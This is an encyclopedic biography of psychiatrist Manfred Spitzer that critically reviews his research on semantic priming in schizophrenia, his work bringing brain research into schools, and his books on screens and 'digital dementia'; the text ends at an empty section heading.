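# Manfred Spitzer: psychiatrist, neuroscientist and science communicator

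## Training, psychosis research and the psychiatric hospital in Ulm

Manfred Spitzer (born 27 May 1958) is a German psychiatrist, neuroscientist and author. From 1997 to 2025 he held the chair of psychiatry at the University of Ulm, in southern Germany, and ran a department of the university's hospital. He is better known to the public for his television series, his lectures and his bestsellers on how screens affect children, especially *Digitale Demenz* ("Digital Dementia", 2012). The broadcaster DW counts him among the best-known neuroscientists in Germany. He also founded a centre that brings brain research into schools, edits the medical journal *Nervenheilkunde* and published a book on artificial intelligence in 2023.

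Spitzer began his scientific career by studying psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality. They may hear voices when nobody is speaking, hold on to beliefs despite clear evidence against them, or talk in a way that others cannot follow. He first approached the subject through philosophy, and later by measuring reaction times and using computer models.

### Degrees and early posts

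Spitzer comes from Lengfeld, near Darmstadt, and studied medicine, philosophy and psychology at the University of Freiburg, partly supporting himself as a musician. According to *Prof. Dr. Dr. Manfred Spitzer*, a profile by London Speaker Bureau, which offers him as a speaker, he earned a diploma in psychology and doctorates in medicine and philosophy. In 1989 he completed his Habilitation in psychiatry, the post-doctoral qualification that German universities require of professors. He then spent seven years as a senior physician at the psychiatric university hospital in Heidelberg, starting in about 1990, counting back from his appointment in Ulm.

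His stays in the United States are harder to establish. London Speaker Bureau mentions guest professorships at Harvard and Oregon but gives no dates. *Prof. Dr. med. Dr. phil. Manfred Spitzer*, a page from a second agency, Expert Marketplace, lists three appointments: visiting associate professor of psychology at Harvard in 1989–1990, visiting scientist in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Oregon in 1992, and visiting full professor of clinical psychology at Harvard in 1994. The list fits the rest of his career, since the first stay fills the gap between his Habilitation and Heidelberg. But the page is advertising copy, and it still presents Spitzer as head of the Ulm hospital department, a post he has left. The agencies also disagree about his rank at Oregon. It seems safe to say that he worked at both American universities, but the number, dates and titles of the Harvard stays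 come from only one agency.

The German psychiatric society DGPPN awarded Spitzer its Duphar research prize in 1992. In 2002 he received the Cogito Prize from the Swiss Cogito Foundation, which supports exchange between the sciences and the humanities.

### What makes a belief a delusion?

Spitzer's first two books were *Halluzinationen* ("Hallucinations", 1988) and *Was ist Wahn?* ("What Is Delusion?", 1989). The second title asks a philosophical question that also matters in practice, because a psychiatrist needs grounds for diagnosing a delusion.

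Early in the twentieth century, Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist who later became a philosopher, listed three marks of a delusion: extraordinary certainty, resistance to argument and impossible content. The third mark is a problem because a deluded person's belief can be true. A man with a jealous delusion is still deluded if his wife really is unfaithful, because his conviction does not depend on anything she has done. Psychiatrists also rarely have the means to check what their patients tell them. Without the third mark, however, the definition includes many religious and political convictions.

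Spitzer defined a delusion as a statement about the outside world that the patient makes as if it were about his own mind. When someone reports a headache, nobody asks for proof, and nobody else can correct the report. People have this authority only over their own states of mind. A patient who insists that his neighbours are poisoning him finds a request for evidence as pointless as most people would find a request to prove that their head hurts. The psychiatrist can therefore recognise the delusion from the form of the claim, without investigating the neighbours.

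The definition does not fit the many patients who waver between belief and doubt, because they lack the certainty it requires. It also does not fit patients who report that somebody is putting thoughts into their head, since they are already talking about their own minds. German psychiatry calls such experiences *Ichstörungen*, disturbances of the self, and Spitzer treated them as a separate problem. The online bibliography *Manfred Spitzer* lists his contributions to the 1988 volume *Psychopathology and Philosophy*, including a chapter in search of a theory of Ichstörungen and another, with Hermle, Oepen and Harrington, on the same disturbances in "model psychoses", the psychosis-like states that drugs can produce in healthy people. A further chapter deals with "the problem of description". Psychiatry has few blood tests or scans that settle a diagnosis, so a vague description of a symptom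 undermines the research that follows. Philosophy's main contribution to Spitzer's early work was to make the descriptions of symptoms more precise, though it could not explain the symptoms.

### The priming experiment

Formal thought disorder is easier to measure than delusion. It is a disturbance in how thoughts link together, is common in schizophrenia, and strikes listeners as loose or derailed speech. *Excessive Attractor Instability Accounts for Semantic Priming in Schizophrenia* describes patients who cannot keep to the topic of a conversation and switch from one idea to the next, sometimes because of a stray word in the previous sentence. The Harvard psychologist Brendan Maher, with whom Spitzer edited a book on philosophy and psychopathology in 1990, had suggested that everyone's words call up related words, but that in these patients the associations are so strong that material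 that should stay in the background gets into the sentence.

Psychologists can test this with semantic priming, the faster recognition of a word after a related word. The participant sees one word (the prime) flash on a screen, followed by a string of letters (the target), and presses a key to indicate whether the string is a real word. People recognise "tiger" faster after "lion" than after "chair". The usual explanation is that memory stores concepts as a network of linked points, and that activity at one point spreads to its neighbours, so "tiger" is already partly active when the word appears.

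The words "lion" and "stripes" are linked mainly through "tiger". If "lion" speeds up the recognition of "stripes", activity must have travelled two steps through the network, from "lion" to "tiger" to "stripes". Psychologists call this indirect priming. The effect is weak or absent in healthy people, presumably because the activity has faded by the second step. If Maher was right, it should be stronger in people with thought disorder.

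Spitzer tested the idea with Braun, Hermle and Maier and published the result in *Biological Psychiatry* in 1993. *Semantic priming in schizophrenia* (Minzenberg, Ober and Vinogradov, 2002) describes the experiment. The group tested 50 inpatients with schizophrenia and 50 healthy controls. On a standard rating scale, 29 of the patients had thought disorder and 21 did not. The word pairs were directly related, indirectly related (such as "chalk" and "black", which "white" connects) or unrelated. The target word appeared either 200 or 700 milliseconds after the onset of the prime.

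The two intervals matter because activity spreads quickly and automatically, whereas deliberate strategies take time. Participants who notice that many pairs are related will start to guess what is coming, but guessing takes about 400 to 500 milliseconds to have any effect. Two thirds of the pairs in this experiment were related, which encourages guessing, so the 200-millisecond condition is the better test of automatic spread.

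In that condition, the thought-disordered patients showed significant indirect priming and the healthy controls did not. The difference between the groups was significant, but at 700 milliseconds it was only a trend. Directly related primes also helped these patients more than the controls at both intervals.

However, people with schizophrenia respond slowly in most reaction-time tests, and slowness alone can look like extra priming. If a healthy person needs 600 milliseconds for an unprimed word and 540 for a primed one, the gain is 60 milliseconds. A patient who takes 50 per cent longer needs 900 and 810 and gains 90, although both are exactly 10 per cent faster with the primed word. When Spitzer's group recalculated the results as percentages, the difference in direct priming disappeared but the difference in indirect priming remained. The argument therefore rests on indirect priming.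 Spitzer and his colleagues concluded that activity spreads further than normal in the semantic networks of thought-disordered patients.

Spitzer's own follow-up studies had mixed results. *Indirect semantic priming in schizophrenic patients* (Spitzer et al., 1993), a second experiment from the same year with 32 patients and 32 controls, reported only a trend towards indirect priming in the patients when prime and target appeared together. A 1994 study of 70 patients found large priming effects at three intervals, but the group took its 44 controls from earlier work and did not compare them statistically with the patients. The clearest support from his laboratory came in 1998, when Weisbrod and colleagues again found increased indirect priming at a short interval, and only in patients with thought disorder.

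Other laboratories did not always agree. Minzenberg and colleagues classified seven studies as showing enhanced automatic spreading, seven as showing normal spreading and two as showing impaired spreading. Four of the seven that showed enhancement came from Spitzer's group. The largest study, by Barch and colleagues with 100 inpatients, found no excess priming, and found reduced priming at 950 milliseconds. Its participants read words aloud instead of judging them, so its results may not directly conflict with Spitzer's.

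The 36 studies available by 2007, pooled together, show no significant difference between people with schizophrenia as a whole and healthy people. The effect size, which is the gap between the group averages in units of standard deviation, is 0.07, and the margin of error includes zero. For patients with thought disorder it is 0.16, small but significant. The effect is larger for indirect priming. Six studies compared thought-disordered patients with healthy controls on this measure, and their pooled effect is 0.56, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.80. The results of the six studies do not differ significantly from one another.

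So the narrow claim of 1993 has held up better than the general one, but it is still not secure. Across the pooled studies, priming was larger where the patients were slower, so slowness may account for some of the effect. In the 13 studies that compared patients with and without thought disorder, the difference in priming was close to zero (0.06), which is hard to reconcile with a theory about thought disorder in particular. Specialists remain divided. *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia* (2023) called the overall results inconclusive, because reduced priming appears about as often as increased priming. But *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness*, a recent theoretical paper, treats it as established that activity spreads faster and more widely, most of all in patients with visible thought disorder.

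### Networks that learn

Reaction times cannot explain why activity would spread too far, so Spitzer turned to neural networks. These are sets of simple connected units, in a brain or simulated in a computer, that learn by changing the strength of their connections. In his 2023 book *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Spitzer recalls that the models he began to study more than thirty years earlier had a few dozen units, while a human brain has 86 billion nerve cells. The models still made it clear to him how learning works.

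The principle is simple enough to do by hand. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, after multiplying each one by the strength, or weight, of the connection it arrives through. When the result is wrong, every weight shifts a little in the direction that would have made it less wrong:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input

A unit might have three incoming connections with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. If the first and third carry a signal of 1 and the second carries none, the output is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the correct output is 1, the error is 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weights of the two active connections each increase by 0.225, to 0.425 and 0.125, while the second weight doesn't change. The same input now produces 0.55, which halves the error, and the next round halves it again. Larger networks, with layers of units between input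 and output, need a more elaborate method to work out how much each connection contributed to the error, but they also improve in small steps over many examples.

Such a network picks up regularities from examples, without anyone programming in a rule. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained one on English verbs and their past tenses, and it went through a phase of wrongly adding "-ed" to irregular verbs, as small children do. What a network has learned is spread across many connections, so damage rarely wipes out any single item. Spitzer points to this "graceful degradation" as something networks share with brains, since both can lose 50 to 70 per cent of their substance and still work surprisingly well, whereas ordinary computers crash.

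Spitzer presented this research to German readers in *Geist im Netz* (1996), published in English as *The Mind within the Net* in 1999. He has described the book as a summary of mostly American research that hardly anyone in Germany knew. It was of interest to psychiatry because it described how researchers could deliberately disrupt a model and observe what went wrong. Ralph Hoffman at Yale had done this to study hallucinations, and Jonathan Cohen and David Servan-Schreiber in Pittsburgh had done it to study thought disorder.

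The Pittsburgh model gives the priming results a possible mechanism. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber treated the chemical messenger dopamine as a "gain" setting, a number G that multiplies a unit's total input before the unit turns it into an output between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−G × input))

If one unit receives a strong input of 2 and another a weak input of −1, their outputs are 0.88 and 0.27 when the gain G is 1, and 0.73 and 0.38 when G is 0.5. Lowering the gain weakens the strong signal, strengthens the weak one and narrows the gap between them from 0.61 to 0.35. The strong signal can represent a close association, "tiger", and the weak one a remote association, "stripes". At low gain, remote associations stand out less from the background than they should, but close ones no longer mask them either, and a speaker choosing the next word has more wrong candidates to contend with.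 Spitzer developed this interpretation in papers on delusions (1995) and thought disorder (1997). In his account of delusions, he added that an acute disturbance that lasts long enough alters the connections themselves through learning, so the false conviction can outlive the state that produced it.

On this account, more dopamine should narrow the spread of activity. Kischka, Spitzer and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a drug that raises dopamine levels. According to *Dopamine-Related Reduction of Semantic Spreading Activation in Patients With Parkinson's Disease*, the drug reduced indirect priming but not direct priming, and later work found something similar in Parkinson's patients on dopamine medication. This is decent support for the account, because the results could easily have contradicted it. Researchers disagree about the effect of too little dopamine. Some think it makes activity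 rise and fall more slowly, others that it makes activity spread more widely.

Another difficulty is that the drugs that calm psychosis block dopamine, which suggests that patients have too much of it. Defenders of the model reply that the brain can have too much dopamine in deeper regions and too little in the frontal cortex. That may well be true, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. Other models also fit the same reaction times. In the attractor model, a thought is a state into which the network settles, and in schizophrenia these states are so unstable that the network moves too soon from one to the next. That would also take a patient from lions to stripes, without any change in how far activity spreads. A simulation can show that a mechanism would be enough to produce a symptom, but other evidence is needed to show that patients' brains work that way.

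Spitzer has written that he did not foresee how this work would develop. Twenty-five years later, "computational psychiatry" is its own research field, and the world's richest companies are building the successors of those tiny networks.

### The hospital department in Ulm

Spitzer moved to Ulm in 1997 as professor of psychiatry and medical director (*Ärztlicher Direktor*), the title of a professor who heads a department at a German university hospital. The department was new, and London Speaker Bureau dates the psychiatric hospital to 1998. The psychiatric hospital is small. In a job advertisement from Spitzer's time, Ulm's university hospital listed 69 beds on one closed and two open wards, 20 day-clinic places, two outpatient clinics and a training institute.

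The appointment gave Spitzer access to brain imaging. In a profile, the OECD places his research between cognitive neuroscience and psychopathology. It says his methods include functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, recordings of the brain's electrical responses, and magnetic stimulation through the skull.

Spitzer also did research outside psychiatry. With the economists Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr, and Bärbel Herrnberger and Georg Grön from Ulm, he published a study in *Neuron* in 2007 on brain activity when people follow a social norm because they fear punishment. Participants lay in a scanner and divided money between themselves and another person, who could punish a mean offer in some rounds but had to accept any offer in the others. Participants gave more when punishment was possible. Those who raised their offers most under the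 threat also showed the largest increase in activity in two frontal regions: the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to register threats and penalties, and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to hold back impulses. Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex was also higher in people who scored high on a questionnaire for Machiavellian traits. The design isolates the threat of punishment quite well because the rest of the situation stayed the same, but these correlations between people cannot establish that either region causes anyone to obey a norm.

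Spitzer's time as director ended in 2025. By 7 May of that year, the hospital named Bernhard Connemann as acting director in the advertisement *Senior Physician (f/m/d) Psychiatry and Psychotherapy* (2025). He was still listed as acting director in *Psychologische/r Psychotherapeut/in (w/m/d) für die Leitung der Psychotherapieambulanz AWIP*, which had a closing date of 16 June 2026. The permanent successor is Robert Christian Wolf, who had worked in Ulm before. Universitätsklinikum Ulm's announcement of his appointment is dated 30 July with no year in the headline, but the advertisements suggest 2026. If that is right, the department went more than a year without a permanent head. Under Wolf it still has 69 beds, and the day clinic has grown to 23 places.

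## Bringing brain research to teachers and doctors

In 2002, five years after moving to Ulm, Spitzer published *Lernen* ("Learning"), a book of about 500 pages on brain research and schools. German pupils had just scored below average in reading, mathematics and science in the OECD's first PISA study, an international test of 15-year-olds, and Germans were arguing about why. By the time Spitzer wrote the preface, he had taken up what he called his new hobbies. He had joined an OECD expert group on the brain and education, started running training courses for teachers, and spoken as an expert at a hearing on PISA in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German federal states.

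Spitzer explained his interest in schools in *Wie lernt das Gehirn?*, a lecture he gave to environmental educators in about 2004. He said that psychiatry deals with people who have learned something wrong and need to learn something new, so learning is central to his work. This fits his earlier idea that learning can entrench a delusion. He also had five children at school, and he thought that scientists already knew enough about the brain to draw practical conclusions for education.

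### Rules from examples

*Wissen und Können*, the fourth chapter in the paperback edition of *Lernen* (Spitzer, 2007), starts with a rule of German grammar. Most German past participles begin with "ge-", but those of verbs ending in "-ieren" do not. A man who has shaved is "rasiert", not "gerasiert". Native speakers get this right without being able to state the rule, even with invented verbs. If dwarfs meet to "partieren", the next day they have "partiert", and kindergarten children know this too. They can't have remembered the word, because nobody had used it before.

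Spitzer took his explanation from neural networks. Because connections change in small steps, events usually have to recur to leave a trace. In the lecture he compared this to a snow-covered park, where the wind covers single footprints but by evening people have trodden a path between the mulled-wine stall and the toilets. Similarly, people who have eaten thousands of tomatoes remember hardly any of them, yet they know what to do with the next one. The exception is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that stores single events and places.

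His best evidence that brains look for rules comes from an experiment with seven-month-old infants. For two minutes they heard three-syllable "sentences" with the same pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The researchers then played sentences made from new syllables, some in the familiar pattern and some in the other, and measured how long each infant looked towards the loudspeaker. The mothers wore headphones so that they could not influence their children. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was new. Since all the test syllables were new, the infants must have picked up the pattern itself.

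Spitzer uses examples of skills to support the claim that learning is slow. In one type of experiment, people press keys in response to numbers on a screen without knowing that the numbers follow a repeating sequence. They get faster well before they notice the repetition. When the sequence changes, they slow almost to their starting speed, so most of the gain came from learning the sequence. Cigar rollers keep improving for one to two million repetitions. Professional violinists have practised for about 1,000 hours by age ten and more than 10,000 by age 20, roughly twice as much as mediocre string players. Spitzer also uses these practice figures in *Musik im Kopf* ("Music in the Head", 2002), his book on music and the brain.

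These findings don't support one another as closely as Spitzer suggests. The infants needed two minutes, not thousands of hours, so their experiment is evidence that infants can find rules, but not that learning is slow. The violinists' figures show only a correlation, and children who play well may be more willing to practise. Still, few people would dispute that skills need a lot of practice.

Spitzer concludes that schoolchildren need many good examples rather than rules to memorize, and that they will work out the rules themselves. A rule that a teacher states becomes a skill only if pupils apply it repeatedly. He does not oppose teaching explicit grammar, which can help foreign-language learners produce their own examples.

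### Attention, emotion and sleep

*Lernen* devotes separate chapters to attention, emotion and sleep. On attention, Spitzer told his audience that the brain cannot help learning, but learns whatever it is busy with. If pupils text under the desk while the teacher discusses Goethe's *Faust*, they learn from the text messages.

In Spitzer's view, emotion helps people find their way in a complicated world and so is not opposed to reason. Hille (2006), in *Transferzentrum für Neurowissenschaften und Lernen (ZNL)*, reports that people in a brain scanner remembered more of what they had learned in a good mood than in a bad or neutral one. Learning in a good mood activated the region around the hippocampus, while learning in a bad mood activated the amygdala, which assesses danger. Hille's list of studies on this subject includes one from 2003 that Spitzer co-wrote. The participants lay almost motionless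 for an hour, in conditions quite different from those in a classroom.

Sleep matters because the hippocampus stores new details only temporarily, before they are transferred to the cortex. A mouse that has learned its way through a maze loses the knowledge if surgeons remove its hippocampus right after, but keeps it if they wait a week. The transfer takes six weeks in rats and months or even a year or two in humans, judging by patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides. According to Spitzer, the transfer happens in deep sleep and the brain reworks the material in the dreaming phase that follows, a cycle that repeats five or six times a night. He therefore told his students that staying up all night before an exam was the stupidest idea they could have.

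In a 2003 review for an education journal, titled *Manfred Spitzer*, Albrecht Wacker praised the book's clear explanations but thought that its final part, on schools, consisted of opinion and personal experience. For example, Spitzer had called the teacher by far the most important factor in learning, whereas education research gave less weight to teachers' personalities. Wacker noted that Spitzer largely ignored that research.

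### The centre in Ulm

Spitzer founded the Transferzentrum für Neurowissenschaften und Lernen (ZNL) in April 2004. Hille, its head of research, said its task was to find out whether brain research could contribute anything to learning in schools, a more open question than the one Spitzer had answered in *Lernen*. The first funding period ran until March 2009. A foundation of the state of Baden-Württemberg paid for five posts and the state of Bavaria for two, and the centre raised further money for individual projects. Legally, it was a project of the psychiatric university hospital.

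Apart from administrators and student assistants, Hille lists 22 people at the centre for neuroscience in schools, 14 of them psychologists. The others were two education researchers, two teachers, a social worker, a media educator, a doctor and a biochemist. The managing director, Michael Fritz, was a former head teacher. The psychologists had access to a scanner and to EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

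Teachers helped choose the questions, since researchers unfamiliar with everyday school life can easily ask useless ones. Some also helped set up the experiments, according to the OECD's *Brain research meets the classroom*. It called the ZNL the first centre of its kind in the world and counted more than 20 projects. At the centre's tenth anniversary celebration in 2014, Bruno della Chiesa, the former head of the OECD's brain project, gave a talk on what people can and cannot expect from neuroscience.

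One early project dealt with dyslexia. The sounds "b" and "p" differ within about 20 milliseconds, and some children seem to process them too slowly to tell them apart, although their ears work normally. This can later make reading and spelling harder. Young children can't easily report what they hear, but the researchers could use EEG to measure whether a child's brain distinguished "ba" from "pa", so this is probably the project in which brain measurements were most useful. The researchers were also developing an online test and training games for kindergartens, so that teachers could spot such children before they had spent months failing to learn to read.

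Another project tested whether exercise helps learning, partly by having vocational-school students jog three times a week on top of their eight-hour days. In a third project, pupils wore a heart monitor for 24 hours. A faster heartbeat while the body is at rest suggests emotion, but the monitor cannot distinguish joy from anger. Hille's 2006 account describes how these studies were designed but gives no results from the jogging or the heart monitors.

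The centre was quicker to train teachers. In June 2008 more than 120 teachers and educators from three states attended its workshops in Ulm, as announced in Universitätsklinikum Ulm's *"Netzwerk für Gehirnforschung und Schule" ist ausgewählter Ort im Land der Ideen* (2008). They practised, for instance, teaching technology with building kits and playing movement games to train executive functions, which include working memory and flexible thinking. By the centre's tenth anniversary, announced in ZNL's *10 Jahre Forschung für die Praxis und mit der Praxis* (2014), the programme included a scheme linking kindergartens with primary schools and a course teaching kindergarten staff how children learn to regulate their emotions. Spitzer was still the overall head, with Hille as managing head. MINTvernetzt's *ZNL TransferZentrum für Neurowissenschaften und Lernen, Universität Ulm*, a more recent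 but undated directory entry, lists science and technology teaching as the centre's focus and does not name a head.

### What can a teacher do with it?

A few months after the ZNL opened, the cognitive psychologist Elsbeth Stern, then at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, published the main objection. In *Wie viel Hirn braucht die Schule?*, Stern (2004) found brain research fascinating but thought it supported only very general conclusions about teaching.

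Her argument depends on a distinction, blurred in Spitzer's examples, between what children learn without lessons and what they have to be taught. Evolution has prepared them to walk, talk and count small quantities, but not for writing, fractions or Newton's laws, which took humanity thousands of years to develop and which schools exist to teach. A child learning fractions, for example, knows that 8 is more than 7 but has to accept that 6/8 is less than 6/7. Many children believe that a heap of rice has weight but a single grain has none, because they think of weight as how heavy something feels. Adults on the Trobriand Islands in the Pacific who had never been to school also had no other concept of weight, so the cause is missing instruction rather than an immature brain. To help, a teacher has to know how pupils misunderstand the particular subject. Stern thought that developmental psychology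 and the history of science had more to offer here than facts about the hippocampus.

This is a serious problem for *Lernen*, because its main model of learning is how children acquire their mother tongue. Spitzer anticipated part of it in his lecture, where he denied that language is a special case and insisted that the whole brain works by extracting rules. But even if he is right about the mechanism, pupils may not discover the rules of fractions from examples as easily as they pick up participles. The cigar makers and violinists don't settle the matter either, because their skills are largely movements.

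The education researcher Nicole Becker had worked on a project that the neuroscientist Gerhard Roth set up to test the value of brain research for education. In *Die neurowissenschaftliche Herausforderung der Pädagogik*, Becker (2006) pointed out that Spitzer and others were using newspapers to demand new methods from education research, although nobody yet knew exactly how their findings might be useful to it. The advice was also inconsistent. Reinhartz (2007), reviewing a collection of essays on learning and the brain, compared the contributors' recommendations for structuring lessons and found them confusing.

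Eight years after her book, Becker's *Mehr verstehen, besser handeln?* (2014) surveyed what had become a large number of publications. Most recommended good relationships, stimulating surroundings and a relaxed attitude to mistakes. Psychologists and educators already agreed on this advice, which was too general to guide teaching. In interviews, teachers said they wanted brain research less for new methods than to confirm what they were doing and justify it to parents. But some reported that they now set clearer goals and handled mistakes differently, so the research may have encouraged good habits even where it added no new knowledge.

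Becker also criticised a study of school sport by Kubesch and Kiefer. Kiefer had co-written the 2003 paper on mood and memory with Spitzer. Kubesch and Kiefer called for more physical education because fitness could help executive functions develop, but did not explain what that would change in a lesson. The centre in Ulm had been teaching movement games for the same purpose since at least 2008.

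Spitzer and his colleagues acknowledged the limits of brain research more than their critics sometimes implied. The preface to *Lernen* warns that the book contains no recipes and that nobody can derive a school system directly from brain research. Hille wrote that neuroscience cannot tell teachers how to introduce the concept of force in year 7, but that it provides a framework whose basic laws they should avoid breaking. Hille compared this to engineering, where people who ignore physics can build cars, but not world-class ones. Spitzer used the same example of teaching force to attack his opponents. He doubted that there was one right way to introduce the concept, because teachers and children differ, and he complained that the Max Planck institutes were spending millions looking for it.

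These concessions leave a much smaller disagreement, about whether the framework rules out any teaching that psychology would have allowed. Neither Spitzer nor Hille gives a convincing example. Memory researchers, for instance, had long recommended spreading practice over time, and they did not need to look at synapses to do so. The ZNL required researchers to test new methods with ordinary teachers and pupils before passing them on, which is sensible, but education researchers do the same. Stern therefore has the better case on teaching, but the ZNL's is stronger on diagnosis, and its critics partly agree. Stern considered neurobiology very important for detecting hearing and vision problems in infants, and she thought imaging might one day show whether a pupil who fails at a task is nevertheless thinking hard about it.

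Spitzer was critical of the field that grew up around his books. Asked in an interview how educators should use brain research, he replied, "I warn against applied brain research by education professors." He dismissed "neurodidactics" as a fantasy of educators that had nothing to do with brain science. Becker found this odd because these educators liked to quote Spitzer.

### The editor's essays and the television series

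Spitzer reached doctors through *Nervenheilkunde*, a journal of neurology and psychiatry that appears eleven times a year. The journal's *Impressum* (2025), or masthead, lists him as its only editor (*Herausgeber*), with four section editors (*Schriftleiter*) under him, two for neurology and two for psychiatry.

Spitzer has written long editorials for the journal *Nervenheilkunde* on subjects that range well beyond psychiatry and now include artificial intelligence. Schattauer, the Thieme imprint that publishes the journal, has also collected them in books for general readers, such as *Dopamin und Käsekuchen* ("Dopamine and Cheesecake", 2011).

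Medical journals have always printed their editors' opinions, so there is nothing improper about this, and doctors know the difference between an editorial and a study. But an editorial does not normally go through peer review, in which independent specialists check a manuscript before a journal accepts it, and here the author is also the editor. A reader who later finds the essay cited with a volume and page number may take it for a research article. The journal's name is evidence that Spitzer was addressing colleagues, but they had not necessarily checked his claims, so the reliability of each editorial depends on the studies it cites.

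His largest audience was probably on television. *Geist und Gehirn* ("Mind and Brain"), his series on BR-alpha, the educational channel of Bavaria's public broadcaster, ran to about 200 episodes. In his lecture of about 2004, he described his weekly slot, Fridays at 10:45 p.m., as a bedtime programme for adults. He also said that he had no television at home because of his children, and advised the audience to throw theirs away.

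## The books on screens, smartphones and "digital dementia"

In 2005 Spitzer expanded his advice to throw out the television into a book, *Vorsicht Bildschirm!* ("Beware of the Screen!"). He reviewed medical and psychological research on television and concluded that it makes people fat, stupid and aggressive. He calculated that a German school week of 35 lessons, each 45 minutes long, averages 3.75 hours a day over seven days, while Germans watched television for a little over three hours a day. This worried him because, if the brain learns whatever it is busy with, as he had told teachers, children had almost as much time to learn from television as from school.

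By 2018, Spitzer had published three more books on the subject. In *Zehn Jahre Digitale Demenz*, a retrospective on the first ten years of the best-known book, Spitzer (2022) counted more than 3,000 references across all four.

### From television to the smartphone

*Digitale Demenz* (2012) moved on to computers and the internet, focusing on thinking and child development. It topped the *Spiegel* bestseller list from 27 August to 9 September 2012, and the publisher reported translations into 17 languages. Spitzer also received insults and death threats over the book, especially after he appeared on the talk show *Anne Will*. The state media centre of Baden-Württemberg accused him of demagogic simplification in a statement commissioned by the state's education ministry.

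Spitzer (2015), in *Cyberkrank!* ("Cyber-Sick!"), replied that readers had come to agree with him, because more than 80 per cent of the earlier book's Amazon reviews were by then favourable. Those reviews reflect its popularity among people who chose to read and review it. The new book extended his argument from the mind to health in general, with chapters on addiction, stress, anxiety, sleep, sex and depression. Spitzer compared digital technology to a drug whose side effects may differ between young and old, and asked whether anyone would give their children an untested medicine.

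*Die Smartphone-Epidemie* (2018) dealt with smartphones, which had barely existed when Spitzer began writing about screens. He repeated his charges about weight, mood and schooling, and added that smartphones undermine people's trust in one another and the foundations of democracy. He also wrote that the evidence against television was about as clear as the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

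In the same year Spitzer published a book on loneliness, *Einsamkeit* (2018). He distinguished loneliness, which is a feeling, from social isolation, which researchers can measure by counting a person's contacts. In one study of 11,825 people the two correlated at only 0.2. He argued that social networks make young people lonelier, and cited a survey of 1,787 young American adults in which lonelier people used them more. Christian Stöcker, who teaches at a Hamburg university, criticised him in *Bestsellerautor über Einsamkeit* (2018), a column for *Der Spiegel* with the subtitle "The Spitzer Method" and the web headline "The internet is to blame for everything". The headline is unfair to the book as a whole, because Spitzer also blames city life, television and indulgent parents. But the criticism has some merit on social networks, because a survey at a single moment cannot show whether Facebook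 makes people lonely or lonely people turn to Facebook. Song and colleagues, who reviewed eight studies with 8,798 users in 2014, thought the second more likely.

### What "digital dementia" means

Spitzer did not invent the term "digital dementia". He told the interviewer Edith Moroder that doctors in South Korea had noticed memory lapses, poor concentration and emotional flatness in young adults who used digital technology intensively, and had given the condition that name. His written source is a *Korea Times* article from 2007.

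Spitzer's own argument is about the dementia of old age, an illness that distracted 20-year-olds do not have. He defends the word "dementia" by pointing to its Latin roots, which suggest a descent of the mind, and to the similarity between the young people's symptoms and mild cognitive impairment, which can be an early stage of dementia. But similar symptoms can have quite different causes, so the Korean reports give little support to his argument about old age.

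That argument has two premises: screens impair young people's development and education, and the level of education people reach in youth is the most important protection against dementia that anyone can influence. Spitzer concludes that excessive screen use in youth makes dementia in old age more likely. He explained the second premise to Moroder by comparing two descents. Someone walking down a sand dune soon reaches sea level, while someone coming down Mount Everest can descend for a long time and still be high up. Researchers call this cognitive reserve. Two people may lose the same amount of mental ability, but the one who started with more takes longer to reach the point where everyday life becomes unmanageable.

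The argument holds only if screens disturb learning, the pupils affected end up less educated at 20, and lower education makes dementia start earlier.

### Do screens disturb learning?

Spitzer bases this argument on his theory of learning. According to the medical news site DocCheck, he holds that people learn better the more deeply they work through a subject, so they learn less when a computer does the work for them.

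His best evidence is about distraction. At the US military academy West Point, Carter, Greenberg and Walker randomly assigned students to classes with or without computers, and those without learned significantly more. Because the assignment was random, the computers are the likely cause. Ravizza and colleagues found that students with laptops spent a third of class time on activities such as shopping, chatting and watching videos, and that those who did so most got the worst grades. Time spent on course material online was unrelated to grades. Glass and Kang allowed devices in half the sessions of a college course with 118 students. In those sessions, students did just as well on quizzes during class, but they did worse on the same material in later exams.

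The case against computers as teaching tools is weaker. Spitzer's evidence to the parliament of Hesse, *Risiken & Nebenwirkungen digitaler Informationstechnik* (2016), lists the One Laptop per Child programme, which covered more than a million primary pupils in Peru, Uruguay, Argentina and Rwanda. His table records no difference in learning, many broken laptops and only 20 per cent of the laptops in use after two years. These findings are a good argument against spending the money, but they do not show that the laptops did harm. He also relies on data from more than 50 countries, where spending on school computers correlated at −0.5 with the change in PISA results. That correlation accounts for a quarter of the differences between countries (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). It does not show that the computers lowered the results, since governments may spend more on technology when results are already falling.

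Spitzer's own research group found that educational software helped sixth-graders learn fractions, in a classroom experiment he published in 2014 with Scharnagl, Hille and others. He accepts the result, provided that teachers embed the software in ordinary lessons. His position is close to that of GMK, an association of media educators, which objected to *Digitale Demenz* in September 2012 that effectiveness depends on content and method, not on whether there is a computer in the room.

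For younger children, Spitzer cites Madigan and colleagues, who followed more than 2,500 Canadian children at the ages of two, three and five. More screen time at one age predicted weaker development at the next, but weaker development did not predict more screen time later. Spitzer concludes that this rules out reverse causation. The finding is strong evidence against it, but a third factor, such as growing family strain, could still increase screen time and hold back development.

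### Does less learning mean less education at 20?

The second step has the least evidence behind it. The classroom studies measured exam results over weeks or months, and a student who loses a few marks does not usually leave school earlier. The closest evidence Spitzer offers is long-term research, cited in *Die Smartphone-Epidemie*, that links hours of television in childhood to a lower level of education in adulthood. That research concerns an older medium, and children who watch a lot of television may differ from others in ways that also affect their schooling.

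According to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, Spitzer also said in a lecture that average intelligence is falling in highly developed countries. Even if this is true, a national trend alone does not show what caused it, because diet, schooling, migration and the tests themselves have also changed since the 1990s.

### Does less education bring dementia forward?

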